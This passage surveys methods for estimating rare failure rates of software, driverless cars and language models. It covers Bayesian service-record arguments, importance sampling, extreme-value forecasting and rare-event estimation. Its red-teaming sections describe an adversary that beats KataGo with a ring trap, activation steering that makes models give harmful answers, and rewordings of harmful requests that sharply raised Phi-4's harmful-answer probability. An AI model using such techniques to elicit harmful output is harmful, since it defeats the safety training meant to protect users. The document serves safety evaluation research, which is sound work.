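Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each bug is about four times rarer than the one before, and the program reaches the required reliability once testers have removed 23 bugs. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that must be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these figures assume the curve still holds at failure probabilities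 hundreds of billions of times lower than any in the data.

Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054 units, and testing had taken about 70 times that long. The estimated mean time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

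This happens because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Each successive repair lowers the failure rate by less, and the next fault takes longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A tester would almost never see one of these faults. But if 10,000 customers ran the software continuously, each such fault would cause about two errors a year. If those errors were catastrophic, a single fault would produce a failure rate more than 20 times the aviation target.

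A repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain confidence in the repaired version is to run it for a long time without a failure.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian inference to work out what a failure-free run shows. An observer starts with a prior, which here describes beliefs about the software's failure rate, and updates it using the test results.

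Suppose failures occur at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The chance of running for t₀ hours without a failure is then e^(−λt₀). An observer who knows nothing about the software might treat every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability density for λ is

t₀ × e^(−λt₀)

which favours low rates. For any given λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the density gives

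probability of surviving another t hours = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where the integral runs over all λ from zero to infinity. When t equals t₀, the answer is one half. Software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer must already have seen a billion. If we count requests instead of hours, the assistant's 10,000 clean tests give it about one chance in 10,000 of handling 100 million requests without a failure.

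The same density gives a 5% probability that λ exceeds 3/t₀. The rule of three gives the same bound, but here the 5% is a degree of belief.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is "rather unrealistic". It treats a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures per hour as being as plausible as a rate between zero and one. But another common prior for representing ignorance, which favours low rates, gives no usable prediction when the test contains no failures.

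### When the prior carries the claim

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, including who built it, how it was built, and how similar systems have performed. One might therefore object that calculations that assume no prior knowledge are far too pessimistic.

Prior knowledge can make up for a short test, but most of the confidence in the system then comes from that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours but is tested for only 1,000. They look for priors that would lead an observer to accept the system after a test with no failures. With one such prior, the test raises the observer's estimate of the system's chance of surviving a million hours from 45.8% to 50%. With another, the increase is from 49.9% to 50%.

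The developer's track record is one possible source of a strong prior. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n of its past uses, an observer who started from ignorance should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to its succeeding next time. After ten successes in ten attempts, the observer should still give the next system a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity for software.

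A small doubt about a system can raise its average failure probability far above the claimed figure. Strigini (2025), in a talk, gave the example of an expert who is 90% sure that a system fails once in ten million missions but allows a 10% chance that it fails once in a hundred. The average failure probability is then about one in a thousand, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Such doubts are reasonable because assessments made before a system enters service sometimes prove badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example.

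Failure-free service can quickly remove this doubt. A system that fails once in a hundred missions would almost certainly fail within a thousand, so a thousand clean missions bring the average down to about 1.5 in ten million. But if the doubt is that the system fails once in 100,000 missions, the same record hardly changes the average, which stays at about one in a million.

### Reasoning from the worst prior

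Few assessors can justify a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some level, and then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to driverless cars. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the probability of a fatality per mile is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most p, a less demanding limit. After n miles without a fatality, the lowest confidence consistent with that belief is

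θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

In the worst case, the assessor places all remaining doubt on a failure rate just above p, the highest rate the requirement allows. Of all unacceptable cars, those with this rate are the most likely to have a failure-free record.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles self-driving cars must drive without a death before an assessor can be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence in this needs 476 million. The rule of three, which doesn't use prior confidence, gives 275 million.

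The figure of 69 million depends more on the prior than on the driving. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 47% chance of covering that distance without a death. The prior odds are already 9 to 1, and the record only has to raise them to 19 to 1. However far the cars drive, this prior cannot support a claim that they are safer than ε, because the assessor expressed no belief about lower rates.

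*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the worst-case approach to the probability that software will operate without failure in future.

### Releasing a system in stages

Certifiers do not need to show in advance that an aircraft type will be safe for its whole service life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 series, which had already made more than 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might number only about a thousand. But a new type has few aircraft in its first six months, and the tests, together with confidence from the development process, may be enough to cover the flights in that period. If those flights go well, they become evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger. *Bootstrapping confidence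 in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a way to manage such a release so that the risk stays acceptable while the evidence grows.

The assistant's developer could do the same, allowing a total of 10,000 requests at first, then 20,000, then 40,000, and so on. An observer who starts from ignorance would give each doubling only an even chance of passing without a failure. Reaching 100 million requests takes about 13 doublings, so the chance of getting there without a failure is again about one in 10,000. Staging therefore does not make a clean record more likely, but it lets the developer stop soon after the first failure. That helps greatly if the first failure is a wrong answer about tax, but it is too late if the first failure is a catastrophic error.

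### The same authors 20 years later

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of one proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for a reactor 20 years earlier.

Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. But the longer the test, the more its conclusion depends on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that judges the outputs can be trusted. Formal proofs had also improved, but nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such data, it is hard to say how strong a prior a proof should support.

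They also corrected a common misreading, that they had set a fixed limit on the lowest failure rate anyone could demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set no such limit, because what a developer can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget.

### The distance driverless cars would need

Driverless cars have built up one of the largest public service records of any system based on machine learning. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

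Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Showing a difference between two drivers who both have accidents takes more miles. If driverless cars had a death rate 20% below that of humans, a study would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at the same confidence level.

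### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 |
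| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| Death | About 3 deaths, at Kalra and Paddock's national rate | No separate count |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than the human benchmark. With about 180 crashes, luck cannot explain a difference this large. The choice of benchmark affects the result more than chance does. Waymo raises the human figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

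Waymo's record would look very different against a national benchmark. It had about 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, not far below Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 77 injuries. But the national figure counts injured people, includes quiet roads and freeways, and leaves out unreported injuries. Waymo's benchmark counts vehicles involved in injury crashes, so a collision between two cars counts twice. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's taxis drive most.

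The counts of serious-injury crashes are small, but the difference is still clear. If Waymo's cars really averaged nine such crashes over this distance, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be only about 2%, so the true reduction is probably at least 85%.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them only within the category of serious injury or worse. If none of its crashes had been fatal, its record would be about four million miles short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. By the exact calculation, it would need about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two.

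A single crash can therefore change the conclusion, even if the driverless car did nothing wrong. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's figures stop in June and do not cover Dallas, but its method counts crashes regardless of fault, so it would include one like this.

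The length of record an assessor needs also depends on their prior beliefs. If this record contained no deaths, it would be nearly four times as long as Zhao and colleagues' confident assessor needs, but little more than half as long as their sceptical assessor needs.

### New software and different roads

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles combines all its software releases, because dividing the miles among them would weaken the statistics. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) more strictly requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software, so each version needs some road testing of its own.

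Suppose the current version had driven 20 million miles. Human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars about 13 at their average rate, so the company could see a clear difference. But if there were no deaths, the company could conclude only that the death rate is below about 15 per 100 million miles, a limit roughly 14 times the human rate.

Dividing the record by city has a similar effect. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance and would have about a 15% chance of having none.

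Evidence from an old version can support a new one if there is good reason to think the new one is no worse. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor started with 90% confidence that it met the engineering goal. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% confident of this needs the new version to drive about 19 million miles without a death, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million the old version needed because the assessor's prior belief in the new version is weaker than it was in the old one.

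More evidence from the old environment makes up for this doubt only up to a point. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that has moved to a new environment and completed 200 test scenarios there without a failure. With no evidence from the old environment, confidence in its safety is 84.4%. A thousand failure-free scenarios in the old environment raise that to about 89.9%, where it levels off at a limit set by the assessor's prior beliefs.

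Road type matters for the same reason. Waymo's benchmarks exclude freeways because its cars have driven only limited distances on them. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A car that rarely meets a closed ramp can build an excellent record on ordinary streets without revealing this fault, and repairing the fault produces another new version.

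### What a clean record leaves open

Ladkin (2015) argues in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that a service record supports a statistical claim only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. For example, some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail repeatedly, even though its inputs are otherwise identical to those in the record.

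Engineers may also be wrong about which conditions matter. In another of Ladkin's examples, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of service with normal reception would not have revealed this dependence.

The record must also include every failure. It is reasonable to expect this for serious car crashes, but users of an assistant may not notice a wrong answer or may never report it. If only 1% of failures come to light, 100 million requests without a reported failure limit the failure probability to about three in a million, not three in 100 million. The next 100 million requests could then produce as many as 300 failures on average.

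Even a perfect record gives only an upper limit on the rate of a failure that has never happened, and no example of what it would look like. Littlewood and Strigini note that the Bell telephone system's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

The limit is even weaker for failures that affect every unit at once. Suppose a company has sent 100 software updates to its whole fleet without a disaster. The company has only 100 observations of what an update can do, no matter how many millions of miles the cars drove between updates. By the rule of three, the chance that the next update causes a disaster could be as high as about 3%.

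## Experiments that search for failures and reweight them

A service record grows only as fast as people use the system, but a developer who can choose the test inputs doesn't have to wait for failures. They can test the inputs most likely to cause them, then reweight the results to correct for that choice.

### How reweighting recovers the true rate

Suppose one request in 10,000 asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the assistant gets 1% of these questions wrong. If it makes no other mistakes, its failure probability is one in a million, and a test of 10,000 randomly sampled requests has a 99% chance of finding no failures.

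The developer instead draws 10,000 requests from a new distribution in which questions about two medicines are 1,000 times as common. These questions make up 10% of the test, or about 1,000 requests, and the assistant fails on about ten of them. Each failure was 1,000 times as likely to appear in this test as in ordinary use, so the developer counts it as a thousandth of a failure. The ten failures therefore count as 0.01 of a failure, and dividing by 10,000 requests gives a failure rate of one in a million, which is the true rate.

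This method is called importance sampling. If an input x has probability p(x) in use and q(x) in the test, its weight is p(x)/q(x), and

estimated risk = average over the test inputs of [ p(x)/q(x) × loss on x ]

The estimate is right on average because the chance of drawing an input, q(x), cancels the q(x) in its weight, leaving the loss multiplied by p(x), which is that input's contribution to expected risk. In the example, the number of failures typically varies by about three in either direction, so the estimate is usually within a third of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need ten million requests for the same precision.

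The method works this well only if the developer has guessed correctly where the failures are. Suppose the assistant also fails on every question about a certain antivenom, and these make up four requests in a million, which brings the true failure probability to five in a million. The developer doesn't know about this weakness, so antivenom questions are about as rare in the new test as in ordinary use, and there is a 96% chance that none appears. The estimate then stays at about one in a million, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 4% of tests, an antivenom question appears with a weight of about 1.1 instead of 1/1,000, so this one failure raises the estimate to more than 100 in a million.

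The estimate is correct on average over all possible tests, but a developer who runs one test will almost always get a figure that is too low. The developer can't detect the problem from the results, because an assistant without the antivenom flaw would produce the same ones. If the new distribution left out antivenom questions altogether, even the average would be too low.

The ideal test distribution would contain only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in use. Every sample would then have the same weight, equal to the failure probability, so a single sample would give that probability exactly. But nobody can build this distribution without already knowing the failure probability, so researchers approximate the distribution.

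### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

Uesato and colleagues, who had calculated that a self-driving car would need at least 100 million miles of test driving, looked for a way to find failures with far fewer trials. In simulation, they trained one agent to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose and another to drive a car around randomly generated tracks without hitting a wall.

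The humanoid agent trained for about 300,000 episodes, each a single attempt at the task. After training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent used in training.

The researchers therefore trained a second neural network to predict, from the starting pose, how likely the agent was to fall. The finished agent fell too rarely to supply enough examples, so they took examples from earlier in training, when weaker versions of the agent fell often. To find a failure, the program drew many starting poses at random, ran the agent only on the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. To estimate the failure rate, it favoured risky poses without always choosing the riskiest, then weighted the results to correct for favouring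 them.

| | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure by random testing | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure with the predictor | 33 | 5 |
| Median reduction | 3,100-fold | 198-fold |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate by random testing | 510,000 | 11,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate with the predictor | 15,000 | 750 |
| Reduction | 34-fold | 14-fold |

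Each search figure is the median over five agents for a task. Each estimation figure is the number of episodes needed for the estimate to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

The predictor helped much less with estimating the failure rate than with finding a failure. A search can stop at the first fall, even one caused by the most obvious weakness, but an estimate has to include every important way of falling in roughly the right proportion, or it will have the antivenom problem. The researchers could check their estimates because they were able to simulate 20 million ordinary humanoid episodes and five million driving episodes. A developer who needs importance sampling because they can't run enough ordinary tests can't make this check.

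Even a rough estimate can help in choosing between agents. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, ordinary testing found no failures in 36 of them and so couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by ordinary testing.

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. The predictor only has to predict which poses are more dangerous than others, not how often the finished agent falls, because doubling all its predictions would change neither the search nor the estimate. If early versions of the assistant often confuse two medicines with similar names, their mistakes probably point to questions that the final version will sometimes get wrong. But if later training introduced a new fault, the early records would not show it.

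Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest running ordinary tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. If the ordinary tests find several failures, the developer uses the estimate from those tests instead. This protects against a bad predictor when failures are fairly common, but the developer still depends on the predictor for failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests.

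A simpler search reran the starting poses that had caused falls during training. It usually needed far fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure, but it found none for one of the humanoid agents. That agent had learned to handle all of those poses but still fell from others.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture an opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human professional when it has time to search ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing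 power as KataGo's own training.

The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. More search helps, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions before every move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

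KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised against it and used it to analyse games, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited this weakness. Ordinary opponents rarely steer the game towards such a ring, so the positions that defeat KataGo contributed almost nothing to its average results. Yet after studying the adversary's games, one of the researchers, a strong Go player, used the weakness to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer.

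These wins prove that the weakness exists, however well KataGo does in ordinary games. They don't show how often KataGo would lose in ordinary play, because the win rate covers only games against the adversary, and the researchers did not reweight it by how often such positions arise between other players. The weakness may hardly matter to someone who uses KataGo to review club games, but the 97% win rate is the more relevant figure for someone who bets on KataGo against a stranger.

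KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions that contained the trap. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when the network searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same May 2023 network, which now searched 4,096 positions per move. The first 50 games had shown only that the original adversary rarely won.

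In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on newer networks and tried two other defences. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, an adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and in 27% when it searched 65,536. After the developers added more trap positions to the training, another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 positions per move. This is the newest KataGo network in the study, so the result doesn't establish whether later ones have the same weakness.

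For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. With modest search, the final version almost always beat the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when that program searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions, so the defence offered some protection. However, the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions.

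The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The new program played at the level of top professionals when it searched enough positions, but an adversary beat it in 78% of games. The researchers suspect that learning from self-play is the cause, since playing only against copies of itself does little to make a program explore such traps.

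Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but for the trained networks each one was largely a new problem. Defending against any fixed attack was easy. If an assistant's developer corrects every harmful answer that a search finds, the same search may find no more of them even though slightly different requests still produce harmful answers.

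### Rare answers to an ordinary request

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so it can answer the same request well thousands of times and then answer it badly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss by checking only one answer per request, using five open models and 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the likeliest next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

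To estimate such rates with fewer samples, the researchers made a version of each model that was more likely to give harmful answers. They averaged the model's internal activity on safe examples and on unsafe ones, then added the difference between the two averages to its activity as it wrote, a technique called activation steering. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Both probabilities are easy to calculate because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes.

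The weight for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. If the altered model makes each of 50 tokens 10% more likely, the answer becomes about 117 times more likely. Very uneven weights make an estimate unreliable, so Angell and colleagues limited the unevenness by blending the altered model's token probabilities with the original's or by switching back to the original model after the first part of the answer.

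Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate harmful-answer probabilities of around one in 10,000. They treated the rate of harmful answers in 10,000 plain samples per request as the true rate. When the probability is one in 10,000, that many samples often contain no harmful answer, so the reference rate is uncertain. The comparison also left out every request for which the plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures.

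### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing events whose true probabilities they could calculate. In their main experiment, a model continues the words "Once upon a time", and the event is that a particular token appears in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token, including those it doesn't choose. For each plain sample, the researchers added up the probabilities that the target token would come next, stopping if it appeared. The average of these sums over many samples estimates the probability of the event. If the model gives the target one chance in ten billion at each of ten steps, the sum is one in a billion, even if the token never appears. For the rarest events, the reference rates were still uncertain by about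 1%.

The method under test, Iterative Unalignment, could not use this shortcut. It had to work from whether the token appeared in each sample. It trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, in four steps:

1. The copy writes 128 continuations.
2. The training program adjusts the copy's parameters to raise a guiding score, which here is the average log-probability of the target token. It subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model.
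3. If the weights become too uneven, the program increases the penalty. It then returns to the first step, for 300 rounds in all.
4. The researchers freeze the copy, draw fresh continuations from it and reweight them.

Because of the guiding score, training can start before the event has ever occurred. Activation steering, by contrast, needs examples of the behaviour.

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, both far smaller than today's leading models. For tokens with a probability between one in 100 million and one in ten million on GPT-2 Small, plain sampling took on average more than 800 times as much computation as their method, even counting the computation used to train the copy. With 50-token continuations, the method needed about 1,100 samples after training to come within a factor of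 ten of the true rate 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. The figure for plain sampling is roughly what the rule of three would suggest, because the event has to occur at least once in the sample.

The advantage shrank for more complicated events. The largest saving was about 35-fold when three tokens had to appear in a given order, and about 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For the most common of these events, training the copy made the method use dozens of times more computation than plain sampling.

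These results are consistent with the limits on ordinary tests, because the researchers used the models' exact token probabilities, chose where to sample, and knew what event they were looking for. The method can still miss part of the event. If the penalty is too weak, the copy learns a few easy ways to produce the token and rarely produces the others, and the estimate comes out far too low. The missed outputs would have very large weights, but they hardly ever appear in the sample, so the observed weights can look reassuringly even.

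Squared relative error, a common measure of accuracy, can hide this error too. It is only 1 for an estimate of zero, but 81 for an estimate ten times too high. By this measure, the estimates improved most over plain sampling for an event with a probability of about one in ten billion, even though those estimates were the worst and mostly too low. Yang and colleagues therefore measured how many factors of ten separated each estimate from the truth, and treated an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

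### Editing outputs towards the extreme

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through possible outputs by small random changes instead of training a new model. They cut a text at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and keep or reject the result by a rule that favours extreme scores. They repeat this many times, varying how strongly the rule favours those scores, then combine the runs with a statistical formula to recover how common each score is under the original model.

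The researchers studied a small model trained on children's stories and asked how often it writes text that is very hard to read. About four million ordinary samples confirmed the estimates for more common readability scores but contained few or no examples of the most extreme ones, where the researchers could check only whether their results were stable. Doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates by nearly 100%, so these are probably accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

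The search also found a failure that few people would have thought to test for. Some of the hardest texts were just a syllable repeated dozens of times. The model assigned them quite a high probability, although nothing similar appeared in its training stories.

| | How the method makes rare outputs commoner | Independent check on the true rate | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Shifts the model's internal activity | 10,000 plain samples per request | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
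| Yang and colleagues | Trains a copy of the model | Token probabilities, down to one in a billion | More than 800-fold for very rare single tokens |
| Dorman and colleagues | Rewrites endings and favours extreme scores | About four million plain samples | No single figure |

Yang and colleagues also ran the MCMC method on their own single-token events, with somewhat more computing power than their method used. It was accurate for moderately rare events but never produced any with a probability below about one in 100,000. Small edits work best when a score measures whether the text is getting closer to the event, and the presence of a single token doesn't provide one. But the basic MCMC method needs only the model's outputs, so outside researchers could apply it to a model whose parameters are secret.

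### One event, one distribution

Suppose the assistant's developer uses one of these methods and estimates that the assistant names a fatal dose in one of every billion answers to a common question about a painkiller. If users ask that question 100 million times, the expected number of such answers is 0.1. An ordinary test of 10,000 requests could not support an estimate that low, but the estimate applies only to that question in that wording.

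A small change in a request's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, rewording raised the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is too small to confirm by plain sampling, but the rewordings with the highest estimates soon produced harmful answers when sampled this way. A developer would have to sample requests as well as answers to cover what users actually ask. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton have applied importance sampling to inputs instead of answers, for models that always choose the most likely next token.

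The estimate also depends on how the developer identifies failures. A program can tell with certainty whether a token appears, but Angell and colleagues relied on AI judges to decide whether an answer was harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a true failure rate of one in a million will look about 100 times higher. If the judge always misses a certain kind of harmful answer, the estimate will omit that kind, however many samples the developer draws.

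## Experiments that forecast unseen failures from milder ones

Importance sampling makes failures common enough to count. A developer can also measure how close the assistant comes to failing on each request, then extrapolate from the closest cases to failures too rare to observe. Hydrologists similarly estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

### What a graded score adds

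Suppose the developer asks the assistant 1,000 questions about medicines, once each, and gets no dangerous answers. A pass-or-fail record treats all the questions alike. But the assistant chooses its words partly at random, so each question has its own probability of getting a dangerous answer, perhaps one in a million for one and one in 100 billion for another. With those probabilities, the developer could see which questions are most likely to get a dangerous answer, and how much higher the highest probability is among 1,000 questions than among 100.

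Such probabilities can also change which model looks safer. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

Measuring a one-in-a-million probability by sampling takes millions of answers. Multiplying the probabilities a model assigns to a specific answer's tokens gives the exact probability of that answer without sampling, but it leaves out every other dangerous answer, including those that give the same advice in different words.

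### Extending a line through the highest scores

Extreme value theory studies the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem resembles the central limit theorem but describes maxima instead of averages. If the distribution of the largest of n independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed shape as n grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. In the Gumbel family, the share of draws above a high level falls roughly exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls roughly along a straight line. A few high values are then enough to estimate the line, and extending it gives the level that much rarer values should reach.

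Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this idea to language models in four steps:

1. For each test query, measure the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a line through the scores can continue indefinitely without implying a probability above 1.
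3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 event and the tenth highest as a one-in-100 event.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points, extend it to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score back into a probability.

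If the line is ln(share of queries above score ψ) = aψ + b, the forecast score for n queries is −(ln n + b)/a. Because the slope a is negative, the forecast rises with n.

In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, the fitted line gives a probability of one in 100 million for the one-in-100 query and one in a million for the one-in-1,000 query. Their scores are −2.91 and −2.63, so each tenfold increase in rarity adds about 0.29 to the score.

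| Rarity of the query | Score | Probability of the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million | Line within the test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million | Line within the test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 | Extended line |
| 1 in 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 | Extended line |

The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will be about 400 times as likely to cause the behaviour as the worst of the 1,000 in the test. An ordinary test of those 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing. The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If each step beyond the test added a fifth more to the score, the forecast probability for the worst query would be about one in 1,000, and if each step added a fifth less, it would be about one in 6,100.

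This forecast, unlike a conformal guarantee, extends beyond the scale of the test because it assumes the line continues. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel family partly by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the average loss falls predictably as computing power grows. Picking the worst of n queries is also a kind of search, so its result might follow a similar rule. Extreme value theory also supports this choice, since Gumbel tails are common, but its theorem describes a limit and doesn't specify how large a test must be before a straight line is accurate.

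### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, had a Claude model write 100,000 queries seeking information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The unwanted behaviour was usually one fixed harmful answer, so they could calculate its probability exactly. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the true value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a log-normal curve to all the evaluation queries, which gave ordinary queries as much influence as the most dangerous ones.

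The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a release look safer than it is.

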